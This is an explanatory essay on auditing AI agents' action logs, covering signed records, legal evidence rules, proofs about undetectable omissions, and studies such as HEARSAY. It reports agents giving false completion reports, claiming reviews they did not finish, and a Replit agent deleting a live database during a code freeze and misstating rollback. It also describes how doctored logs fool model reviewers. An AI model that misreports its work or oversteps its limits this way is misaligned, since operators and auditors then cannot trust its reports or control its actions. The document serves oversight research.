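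Agents often don't check that an action took effect. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI systems, includes an account of a failure by Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The agent issued a command to create a folder and continued without checking that the folder existed. The user who reconstructed the failure identified the missing check as the cause. One more command, to list the directory, would have exposed the problem.

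Reconciliation compares records for a whole period. For example, the auditor of the November claim checks the shop's log against the payment service's list. This is slower than a read-back, and may reveal a mismatch only weeks after the agent has acted on incorrect information.

A third method compares the state before and after the action. Let B<sub>0</sub> be the shop's balance at the payment service before the refund, B<sub>1</sub> the balance afterwards, and M the sum of all other movements in between, with money leaving the account counted as negative. If the €400 refund went through, then

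B<sub>1</sub> − B<sub>0</sub> − M = −400.

If the agent also made the €25 refund in e3 and nothing else happened, M is −25 and the balance should have fallen by €425. The auditor needs a reliable figure for M, which can be hard to get for a busy account. But the comparison can reveal changes that nobody asked about. For example, it can reveal an accidental second refund on order 1003, while a read-back of order 1002 would only confirm the €400.

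Even a perfect read-back doesn't show what caused the refund. An employee may have issued the €400 refund by hand that morning, after which the agent's own request failed as a duplicate. The ledger would show the right amount on the right order, and the shop could wrongly credit it to the agent. Checking the ledger before the agent's request would reveal the existing refund. Better still, the harness can put its unique identifier in the request, so that it appears in the ledger only if that request produced the refund. This still assumes that nobody else could send requests with the agent's identifiers.

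A read-back also shows the state only at the time of reading. If the customer has closed the account, the bank may return the money a week later, and an auditor who checks on 1 December can miss the return on 8 December. The claim should therefore say how long the effect has to last, and the auditor should check again after that period. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) discusses the same weakness for facts that an agent must establish before acting, such as whether a doctor's licence is valid. In that design, each piece of evidence expires after a set time, and the agent must then collect it again. The licence could still lapse before the evidence expires, and Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the expiry time limits this risk without removing it.

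### Does a signed response close the gap?

The evidence is stronger if the payment service signs its response, because the shop can't then make up a response and pass it off as the service's. But the signed response, like the log entry, is still only a statement. The auditor has to ask what information the service had when it signed, and whether the shop could influence what it wrote.

A signed log entry is evidence only of what the service could confirm when it signed. If the service signs "request accepted", the entry is evidence that it accepted the request, but the refund can still fail at any later stage in the table. If it signs after posting the refund to its ledger, the entry is evidence that the refund was committed, but not that the customer's balance changed, unless the bank has reported back. Similarly, a mail provider can usually learn that another server accepted a message,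 but not whether the recipient saw it.

A service owned by the same company as the shop offers little protection against a false account that benefits both, even if the service has its own key. Salfeld-Nebgen's design depends on independent sources. Before a high-risk action, an agent must collect signed statements from separate sources, and a central hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. For a software release, the rule might require that the tests passed, two people approved the code and a scan found no serious security flaws. Salfeld-Nebgen says the hub can verify that a source signed a statement but not that the statement is true. The design also assumes that the sources are honest and their keys are safe.

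The hub also issues signed receipts for completed actions, which can serve as evidence for later ones. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may prescribe a controlled drug to a transferred patient only if an earlier action, the release of the patient's medical records, has the status "executed". If the hub assigns that status when it sends the records, rather than when the new hospital receives them, a doctor could prescribe the drug without the records even though every signature and rule check passes.

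A signed response proves that the action took effect when the service is independent and the claimed effect takes place in its own ledger. For the November claim, a signed ledger extract from the payment company would come close to proof. For claims about what happened to a person or a third company, somebody has to check with that person or company. Customer complaints provide some of this evidence with little effort, since most people who expect €400 and don't get it will complain, but they miss customers who never knew that a refund was due.

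### When the agent reports on its own work

Logs often include a final message from the agent summarising what it did. Even if the harness signs this summary along with every other entry, it is weak evidence for an operator to give an auditor, because the agent is reporting on its own work, including any mistakes it made.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He recovered the data manually. According to the technology news site The Stack,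 Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that included database changes.

The claim that the agent deleted data from the production database is well supported, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged it even though doing so was against his company's interest. Lemkin recovered the data, which contradicted the agent's statement about the rollback. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Masad's explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". If he was right, the false statement came from missing information, and we need not suppose that the agent was trying to deceive anyone.

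Lemkin also posted that the agent had produced fake data and fake reports and had misreported a unit test, a small automatic check of the code. The AI Incident Database rightly qualifies the claim of fabricated test results with "reportedly", because the allegation rests mainly on Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Lemkin later told Fortune that the agent's statement that it had deleted the database was wrong and that he should have challenged it. Given Masad's acknowledgement, he may have meant only that the loss was not permanent. If Replit had signed every message from its agent, the signature on the message about the rollback would still have been valid.

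*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false completion reports, defines the problem by comparing two yes-or-no judgments. Let φ<sub>exec</sub>(x, τ) equal 1 if the observed run τ supports the conclusion that the agent completed task x, and 0 otherwise. Let φ<sub>report</sub>(x, R) equal 1 if the final report R claims or strongly implies completion. The report overstates the work when

φ<sub>exec</sub>(x, τ) < φ<sub>report</sub>(x, R),

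which means that the first value is 0 and the second is 1. This compares the report with the observed run, and the observed run may end before the effect does. If the payment service confirms the €400 refund and reverses it an hour later, both values can be 1. The agent reported faithfully what it had observed, and the customer has no money.

Two studies from 2026 measured how often agents' reports are false, each using a different standard. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) checked reports against the state of a database. Its main data came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final database with the correct result. In one kind of failure, an agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no such refund.

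Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. In 616 of these, or 36 per cent of failures and about 6 per cent of all runs, the agent's closing message claimed success. The share of failed runs with such a claim ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. A search for typical phrases identified the claims, and human reviewers agreed with its labels in 91.5 per cent of a sample of 200. Some of the 616 claims may be less misleading than the label suggests, since an agent can complete a refund it mentions but fail the task because of a different error.

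False success made up 45 to 48 per cent of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3 per cent in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. This difference is consistent with the end-to-end argument, but Advani rightly treats the explanation as a hypothesis. Only the telecom tasks allowed such checks, they produced just 15 false successes, and they also differed from the other tasks in other ways.

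Advani also asked five language models to judge from transcripts whether agents had succeeded. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.64, which here is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. Judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of completion, and giving them the full task specification did not help. A simple classifier based on word patterns did better. When it flagged a tenth of the runs for human review, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge, though half of its flags were false alarms. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may perform better. An operator who can query the database has little reason to rely on either method.

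In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, sets of files to review, such as the code of a billing service. They used the transcript of each run to determine which files the agent had read, counting a file as read if at least one line unique to it reached the model. By this lenient standard, the agents still left one or more files unread in 774 of 1,140 runs.

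| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share of the 774 |
|---|---|---|
| It disclosed that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |
| It did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It claimed to have reviewed everything | 409 | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, which gives 80.4 per cent. The figure depends somewhat on whether silence counts as misleading. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in another 54. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

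The transcript can be used to check the claim here because the claimed event, text from a file reaching the model, happens inside the harness. A signed log of such a run would contain accurate records of the files the agent opened and a false summary at the end, all validly signed. An auditor would have to compare the summary with the tool calls to avoid being misled. For a refund, the tool calls could show that the agent never sent the request, but if the agent did send it and the payment service dropped it, the auditor would need the ledger to find out.

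### Authenticity and truth in the law of evidence

American federal courts also treat a record's origin and the truth of its contents as separate matters. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a qualified person supply this evidence in a written certificate instead of appearing in court. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which the certifier will usually match to the original by comparing hashes. According to the official committee note, a certificate establishes only authenticity. If it shows that a spreadsheet came from a particular computer, the other side may still argue that the spreadsheet's information is unreliable.

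If a shop employee writes "refunded €400 on order 1002" and the shop offers that note in court to prove the refund, the note is hearsay, an out-of-court statement used to prove that its contents are true. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. The exception for business records, Rule 803(6), requires that someone with knowledge made the record or supplied the information at about the time of the event, and that the business made such records as a regular practice. The other side can defeat the exception by showing that the source or the circumstances are untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a railway's own accident report was inadmissible under an earlier version of this exception because the railway had prepared it with litigation in mind. A summary that the shop compiles after a customer sues could meet the same objection. Even if the court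 admits a record, the jury may disbelieve it.

Under Rule 801(d)(2), a customer can use statements in the shop's own records against it without needing a hearsay exception. This makes sense for auditors too. An entry from the operator's harness recording a failed refund deserves more trust than one recording a success, because the operator had less reason to invent a failure.

Log entries that no person wrote fit awkwardly into this scheme, because the rules define a hearsay statement as one made by a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker and coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically were not hearsay. The court treated possible machine error as a matter of authentication, which a party can address under Rule 901(b)(9) by showing that the system produces accurate results. The shop could do this by showing that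 its harness writes "refund made" only when a refund has been made. A valid signature on e2 would not help to show that.

Proposed Rule 707 would hold some machine output to the stricter reliability requirements that Rule 702 sets for experts, including sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. It would apply when a party offers the output without an expert and the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. A routine entry such as e2 would probably fall outside the rule, since reporting that a request was sent takes no expertise. An agent's conclusion that a customer's complaint was fraudulent might fall within it. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and comments closed on 16 February 2026. The proposal has no legal force, and under the statutory timetable for new rules it could not take effect before December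 2027.

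## Can anyone tell what a log leaves out?

An auditor can question entry e2, but has nothing to question if the agent makes a refund and the harness writes no entry for it. Zhao proves that studying the log harder will not reveal the missing entry, however skilled the reader is and however well the shop has signed the log.

### Two Novembers with the same log

The proof starts from a model of who can write what. The audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. Independent writers are parties outside its control, such as the payment service. Zhao assumes that:

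- the audited party writes its own records and may sign them; it may leave out an action, but it never records one that it did not take
- independent writers record accurately whatever passes through them
- the audited party cannot alter or forge an independent writer's records
- an approval that an independent writer records for a signed-in account came from the account's holder
- a complete record contains every event of its kind in its period

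A *world* is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A rule for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Suppose an auditor is checking the November claim that every refund has a log entry, using only the harness log, which contains entries e1, e2 and e3.

1. In one possible November, the agent made exactly these three refunds. The claim is true.
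2. In another, the agent also refunded €60 on order 1004, and the harness wrote no entry. The claim is false.
3. The log is the same in both, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second November, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
5. A sound rule can therefore only return "undecidable".

The argument works for any log. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If it is true, the same log could also have come from a November with one more unlogged refund. A sound rule that uses only the audited party's records therefore never returns "supported". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints make no difference, because they cover only the entries the harness wrote.

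The "rule" can be a program, a language model or an experienced accountant. The accountant may find a log suspicious, perhaps because it has no refunds on a busy Saturday, but an honest shop could have produced the same log.

One of the assumptions, that every logged action took effect, favors the shop. As the queued refund showed, a harness can record an action that never took effect, and a harness built to deceive can invent entries. Dropping the assumption would not make the log better evidence, because even more histories would then be consistent with it.

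Soundness is a strict requirement. If most logs of a certain kind are complete, a rule that always returns "supported" will usually be right, which may satisfy an auditor who can tolerate some errors. But the auditor would have to know how often such logs are incomplete, and that figure also has to come from outside the log.

### Why refuting a claim takes less evidence

Suppose the shop claims that every refund above €100 had a grant. The payment service's ledger contains the agent's €400 refund on order 1002, and the authorisation server's log contains no grant that covers it. If the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued the grant, the claim must be false. The refund took place, because the payment service records accurately, and no grant exists, because a complete log would contain it. The claim would be false even if the shop had lost half its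 harness log, because nothing in the missing half could change either fact.

The assumption about invented actions matters more here, because in Zhao's proof the audited party's own entry also counts as evidence that an action took place. If the harness can log a refund that never happened, an auditor who relies on that entry may report a false violation. The auditor can avoid this by taking evidence of the refund from the payment service.

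To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have exposed any violating refund. Zhao says an independent record is necessary but may not be sufficient. The payment service's list can cover every refund made through that service, which is all the November claim requires. It would not support a claim about all refunds if the agent could also issue store credit or use a second payment company.

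This asymmetry gives operators a reason not to arrange for a second record. An auditor could use that record to refute an operator's claims, whereas an operator with only its own log will more often get "undecidable". Buyers who treat "undecidable" as harmless will reward operators that have only their own logs.

### Numbered entries

A gap in the numbering, such as a jump from 2 to 4, can reveal a missing entry only if someone other than the harness numbers each action when it takes place. If the harness assigns the numbers, an omitted refund never gets one and leaves no gap.

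*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating agents after an incident, uses separate programs that the agent cannot steer to record calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each program numbers the events on its own channel, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. This protects only the channels that have such a program, and the design assumes that nothing important happens on the others.

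The prototype logger by Bindschaedler and colleagues has a similar limit. It groups events into batches and links each batch to the previous one, which exposes a missing batch but not an event missing within a batch, or an action that never passed through the gateway where the logger sits. They suggest remote attestation for the gateway, which would make the logger harder to bypass, but they haven't built it and don't claim it would make the log complete.

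Another option is to have the services that an agent contacts write the records. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the receiving service issues a signed receipt. If the agent's owner finds no receipts, the agent may have done nothing, or it may have acted through services outside the system. The paper sketches a partial remedy, regular "heartbeat" receipts from a fixed group of services, but leaves the problem unsolved in its first version. It also points out that whoever runs the receipt log can withhold a receipt, and a proof that the returned receipts are intact will not reveal this.

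The same ambiguity affects the stages of a run. If a log has no approval step, either nobody asked for approval or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each stage, and they regard measuring missing stages as an open problem.

### Counting the events that should be there

An auditor who knows what should have happened can measure how much of it appears in the records. Brömme proposes the ratio

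C = M / N<sub>expected</sub>.

N<sub>expected</sub> is the number of events that must have a record, according to a policy, workflow or gateway rule defined independently of the log. M is the number of those events for which the auditor finds at least one valid record.

Suppose the shop requires a log entry whenever its customer-service team closes a complaint as "refunded". In November, the team's ticket system contains 250 such complaints, and the auditor finds valid log entries for 240 of them. Then C = 240/250 = 0.96, and the auditor has ten complaints to investigate. A complaint with two entries counts once, so duplicates cannot make up for missing entries.

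If the auditor had no tickets and instead counted the refunds in the log, N<sub>expected</sub> would be 240 and C would be 240/240 = 1. If the harness had lost half of the 250 entries, C would be 125/125 = 1. Each missing entry is left out of both counts, so C would be 1 for any log whose entries are valid.

Even with the ticket system as the source, C = 1 would not prove that the log is complete. A refund the agent made without a complaint would be missing from both M and N<sub>expected</sub>. The expected number could also be unreliable if the agent closes the tickets itself, because a fault that prevents a log entry might also leave the ticket open. Brömme presents the ratio as a warning signal that depends on the quality of the expectations, and leaves testing its usefulness to future work.

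### Matching in both directions

An auditor who has a second record of the events themselves can match entries as well as count them. The auditor has to work in both directions, from the second record to the log to find omissions, and from the log to the second record to find entries for events that never happened.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) and *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) define a version of this test for agents that change files or other data. The test compares the successful actions in the log with the changes between snapshots taken before and after the run. The log passes if both contain the same pairs of operation and target, each the same number of times.

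For the shop, a failure might look like this:

- D: refund on 1001, refund on 1002, refund on 1004
- S: refund on 1001, refund on 1002, refund on 1003

There are three refunds and three log entries, so comparing totals would not reveal a mismatch. Matching them by order shows that the refund on order 1004 has no log entry and the log entry for order 1003 has no refund.

The test ignores timing and content. If the log gave €40 for the €400 refund on order 1002, the operation and target would still match. To catch the error, the auditor would have to compare amounts too, which the decision rule for the November claim could require. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, the software that runs the agent also reports the changes in D. An auditor who doubts that software should get the snapshots from another source.

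Actions that only read data leave no change to find, and *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* puts them outside the test's scope. According to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*, a flaw that Microsoft reportedly fixed in August 2025 let users have Copilot summarise files without creating an audit entry. Comparing the files before and after would not have revealed that access.

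### The Hearsay study

*HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of these ideas on working agents. It was first released in September and later revised to include runs from November. The paper uses "hearsay", a courtroom term, for a record supported only by its writer's word. It tests whether people and models can check such a record by reading it, and whether a second record works better.

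The experiment tested five harnesses for coding agents: three products (Aider, cline and opencode) and two research tools (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Each of the fourteen tasks required the agent to repair a fault in a program. Eight tasks used small codebases and synthetic data to recreate faults from production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Each harness attempted each task twice, with a seven-minute limit per attempt.

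| Set of runs | Model that drove the agent | Harnesses | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 140 |
| Second-driver | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 140 |
| Third-vendor | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 84 |

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including these five. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote it and, in one case, also computed its checksum. The other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. The sixteen include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, but not products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

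A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line behind each one. A model from another company also found that no framework qualified, but it gave partial credit to one more, so the finding that none qualified is firmer than the split between thirteen and three. People checked some of the models' other judgements, but none of those about this property.

To test whether a seal helps, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider's record and made the harness write false records during 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a statement that all tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected, because the harness computes the chain itself.

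### Gaps in an unmodified harness

SWE-agent produced incomplete records without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sends several at once or includes a disallowed argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for another. The saved record omits both the rejected reply and the rejection. In the third-vendor runs, this kind of loss affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records, and 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing. Two of the 37 have no known explanation.

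Since SWE-agent had refused nearly all of these calls, the log probably omits few actions that took effect. An auditor may not need the missing entries to find out what the agent changed, but could reach the wrong conclusion about whether it attempted something forbidden, because the log looks complete.

Across all three sets, Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside ledger and found 33 that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent wrote 31 of them and aider wrote two. The number depended heavily on the model: 4 of SWE-agent's 28 records under Claude Sonnet 5, 12 under DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 under GPT-5.5. This automated count missed four of the 19 affected records in the last set. An operator can therefore change what the log omits by switching models, without touching the logging code. An auditor also can't apply 33 in 365 to another agent as a general omission rate.

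### What readers could tell from the record

The model readers, which the study calls examiners, were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each received the harness's record of a single run, plus two items from outside the harness: the output of the failing test before the run, and the changes to the code at the end. It had to list the agent's steps, name the fault in the program, judge whether anyone had altered the record, and quote the passages that supported its answers. Human volunteers did several of the same tasks on samples.

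For the question about alterations, Dai and colleagues made altered copies of 115 primary records. Each copy had one omission, one rewritten passage or one invented passage. They refined the changes until a version of Claude, shown the original and the copy side by side, could not reliably identify the copy. It chose correctly 57.5 per cent of the time. A DeepSeek model later scored 60.9 per cent, so the changes were subtle but not undetectable.

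| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered copies | Flagged copies with an omission | Flagged clean originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 39% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 85% | 83% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 22% | 20% |
| Human volunteers, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 35% | 10% |

Readers were good at naming the fault, and the record helped them. From the final code alone, no model named it in more than 17 per cent of runs. But the record explains only part of their success, because Claude named the fault in 64 per cent of runs when it had the two outside items but no record.

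The models were much worse at noticing alterations. DeepSeek flagged records with an omission about as often as clean ones. Gemini caught most alterations, but mainly because it flagged so many records overall. At the rates in the table, if 100 of 1,000 records were altered, Gemini would flag about 85 of those and 375 clean ones, so fewer than one in five of its flags would be right. Claude would flag about 49 altered records and 47 clean ones, and miss the other 51 altered records.

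Dai and colleagues also asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether aider's records were faithful accounts. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither could tell an omission from an honest record. They did much better on the invented sentence about passing tests. Claude flagged all 14 records that contained it, and DeepSeek flagged 11. That sentence was detectable because the record contained no output from the tests it described.

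All three models overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Dai and colleagues counted a quoted passage as corroborated if it came from anything except the agent's own words. This standard is lenient because it includes tool output that the harness itself had saved. Claude described 87 per cent of its citations as corroborated, but only 69 per cent met the standard. The figures were 94 and 48 per cent for DeepSeek, and 96 and 41 per cent for Gemini. Only 16 to 22 per cent of citations came from outside the harness, though the study's design capped this share by supplying just two outside items.

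A harsh counting rule probably doesn't explain these gaps. Human raters agreed with the rule on 82 of 100 citations, and when they disagreed with it about who had written a passage, they were usually stricter. The practical risk for an operator is that a model reviewing the log will explain a failure correctly but overstate how well the evidence supports that explanation.

### A ledger outside the harness

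The remedy that Dai and colleagues tested is a second record, which they call a ledger. Every harness has to send messages to the model and act on its environment, so they recorded events at these two boundaries:

- At the model boundary, a relay logs every request from the harness and every reply from the model.
- At the environment boundary, a separate program logs every process that starts and every file that changes. In later tests it also logged each process's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure.

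The harness cannot write to the ledger or delete from it. A hash chain links the rows, and a public service timestamps the latest one. Another small program copies the harness's record as it is written, so if someone edited the record later, it would no longer match the copy.

A program then splits the harness's record into pieces, each one a passage of model text, the arguments of a tool call or the output of a tool. It reports pieces of the ledger's model traffic that are missing from the record as omissions, and pieces of the record that have no match in the ledger as invented or rewritten. For one SWE-agent run, the ledger contained a reply with three tool calls, the harness's refusal, a second reply with one call, and the result. The harness's record contained only the second reply and the result.

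Some text legitimately appears on one side only, such as an error message that a harness writes for itself. The program therefore needs a short list of exceptions for most record formats. A list that is too broad would hide real problems, so it matters whether someone writes it before or after seeing the records.

Giving the ledger to the model readers did not make them better at naming the fault, as their success rate on the primary runs changed by two percentage points or less. The ledger's benefit comes from the mechanical comparison, although Dai and colleagues did not test whether readers with the ledger would find more alterations.

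### How many alterations the comparison found

Together, the two checks found all 28 of aider's deliberately false records. The harder test was to examine one unfamiliar record at a time, as an auditor would, without the original for comparison.

| Altered records | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Inventions found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-driver runs, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 |
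| Third-vendor runs, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 |

The second row is stronger evidence because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule before the first of the third-vendor runs. For the second-driver runs, they added some exceptions after reading the records, which makes the false-alarm rate there hard to judge. In the third-vendor runs, the check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, but these were real omissions by SWE-agent. The rules were also strict enough to detect a mismatch. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean records with the ledger from a different task, the program flagged all 199.

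They later tested cline and opencode under the same fixed rules. The checks found 52 of 56 alterations and raised no false alarms about inventions or rewrites on 56 clean records. Five of the 52 detections depended on a scoring correction, because the planned script could not properly read opencode's exported database.

These figures are not directly comparable with the readers' figures, because the readers judged the primary records. On those records the two checks found 98 of 115 alterations, but the program, unlike the readers, could use the clean originals. Still, the difference on omissions is probably too large for the choice of records to explain.

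Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 records without being detected, in two rounds of 50. The original check caught 65 of the 100. A repaired check, finalized before the second round, caught all 50 in that round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records that the original check had passed. This was a small test, with one attacking model and two rounds, so an operator should expect to keep maintaining such rules.

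### When the model receives the same false result

A ledger of model traffic cannot expose a false record if the harness gave the model the same false information. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing failed software test results to passes before they reached either the model or the record. Of their 14 runs, 11 had a failing result to change. In those runs, the record matched the model side of the ledger, and both falsely showed a pass.

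The environment side had logged the test process's exit code, which indicated failure. Comparing this code with the record exposed the false result in all 11 runs and raised no alarm on 14 control runs. The model fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs anyway. An agent can therefore reach a good final result and still leave a false record of how it got there.

The equivalent for the shop would be a harness that receives "refund failed" and passes "refund made" to both the model and its log. The log would then match a complete copy of the conversation with the model but differ from the payment service's original response.

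### The operator and the edges of the ledger

The harness in this study cannot alter the ledger, but the operator who controls the database can. Dai and colleagues assume this operator is honest, so an auditor who distrusts the operator needs another copy. For the third-vendor runs, they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. The two checks reached the same findings from the provider's copies on all 84 runs. For the later cline and opencode runs, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, and all 426 matched. The provider's copies cover only what was sent to and from the model, so they give no independent account of which processes ran or which files changed.

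The ledger also does not record events that cross neither boundary. In the third-vendor runs, Dai and colleagues blocked all of the harness's network routes except the relay to the model, and no outside connection succeeded. An ordinary agent with open network access could bypass the relay and contact another service. Zhao's argument would then apply again, because one more action could leave both records unchanged. Even at the environment boundary, the ledger contains a process's exit code but not its full output. The one rewrite that the checks missed in the third-vendor runs was in output that never went back to the model.

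Overhead does not seem to be a serious obstacle. The software for recording and comparing events took about 230 lines of code, excluding the rules for each record format, and the relay added a median delay of about 1.2 milliseconds per call. The ledger's essential content took up 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked. The full ledger that Dai and colleagues stored took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version.

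The study covers fourteen short tasks and five coding harnesses, with the research team as the only operator. Agents that work for days, pass tasks to one another or share an account with employees may leave records that are harder to match.

Coding agents are also a favourable case, because many of their effects are changes to files inside the sandbox, where the environment side can record them. A refund happens at the payment company, so a similar ledger around the shop's agent could record only the request it sent and the response it received.

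## What do providers' records add?

The payment company, the model provider and the identity provider may each hold records of the shop's refunds. None of them keeps these records to audit the agent, and each sees only part of a refund.

| Provider | What its records can show | What they leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text it received and returned, when, and under which account | Whether the harness carried out the model's request, and with what effect |
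| Provider of the service acted on | The request that arrived, when and from which account, and any change in its own ledger | Who used the account, and any effect outside the ledger |
| Identity provider | The permission it issued, when and to which account | Whether anyone used the permission, and whether the person who granted it understood it |

### The model provider's stored calls

A provider's record of a call contains the harness's prompt and the model's reply. If the shop's log lists the model's refund request for order 1002 as €40 but the stored reply has €400, the two records contradict each other. The provider also knows which model answered, which an auditor cannot learn from a receipt the shop signed.

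The next call can be just as useful. Harnesses generally send the model the conversation so far, including earlier tool results, so the provider receives the harness's description of what happened moments after the refund. If that description reads "refund failed" and the shop's log now reads "refund made", either someone has edited the log or the harness recorded the result differently in the two places. The stored call works like a checkpoint that holds the content as well as a fingerprint. It does not help if the harness wrote "refund made" in both places from the start.

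The provider's list of all calls under the shop's account can reveal calls that the log omits. But the shop might use a second model from another company, or run one on its own servers, where no outsider keeps a copy. A scheduled script in the harness could also issue refunds without calling a model. So if the provider has no record of a call, that is weak evidence that no refund took place.

### Service logs and shared accounts

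Suppose the shop claims that its agent made no refund above €100 in November. The payment company lists twelve such refunds, all from an account that the agent shares with three employees. The employees' notes explain eleven. The agent may have made the twelfth, or an employee may have made it and forgotten to write a note. The claim can't be settled, even though the payment company's log is complete and accurate.

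Giving the agent its own credential would remove most of this doubt with little effort. The auditor would still need to know that no employee used the agent's credential and that the agent had no access to an employee's. An agent that can read a shared folder may find a password there. Some agents, such as ChatGPT's, sign their web requests, but an agent using someone else's password might not sign, and then signing wouldn't help the auditor.

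### Permissions and the people who grant them

The shop could require a grant for every refund above €100. The manager would sign in to an authorisation server run by an outside identity provider. The server would issue the grant and record the manager's account, the agent's account, what the grant allows and when it expires.

This record proves more when the permission is narrow. An auditor can match "refund €400 on order 1002" to entry e2. If the permission reads "refunds up to €500 for one hour", the agent could have made ten refunds under it, and an auditor could not tell from the identity provider's log which of them the manager had in mind or whether the agent made any. The payment company's log can show how the agent used the permission if each refund request carries the permission's identifier.

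A grant from the manager's account, like an approval signed with the manager's key, does not show that the manager read the request. A record of what the screen displayed and for how long gives some evidence of whether they did. Forty approvals in two minutes leave an average of three seconds for each, which is hardly enough to consider a refund. A slow approval proves little, since the manager may have been doing something else. Grants can therefore support an operator's claim that a manager's account approved every large refund, but not the claim that a manager "reviewed" every one, because no identity provider records that.

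### Evidence of origin and evidence of receipt

Suppose the shop says that it requested the €400 refund on 3 November, and the payment company says that nothing arrived until 20 November. The shop needs evidence of receipt, which is a statement signed by the payment company that the request reached it. If instead the payment company has taken €400 from the shop's account and the shop denies having asked for a refund, the payment company needs evidence of origin, such as the request signed with the shop's key.

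Each company would prefer to have the other's signature before giving its own. An exchange is fair if it ends with both holding the evidence they wanted, or with neither holding any. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner (1999), in *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party*, showed that two parties who distrust each other cannot guarantee a fair exchange on their own. A simplified argument explains why:

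1. At the start, neither company has the evidence it wants. After a successful exchange, both have it.
2. The companies send messages one at a time, and each message adds only to what its recipient holds.
3. Some message is therefore the first to complete anyone's evidence. Its recipient now has everything, while its sender still lacks something.
4. The recipient can stop there, which leaves the exchange unfair.

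Extra rounds of confirmation only move this point to a later message. Pagnia and Gärtner's proof links the problem to consensus, in which separate computers must agree on a value. Earlier work showed that no fixed procedure can guarantee consensus when messages may take any length of time and a computer may crash, because the others cannot tell a crashed computer from a slow one.

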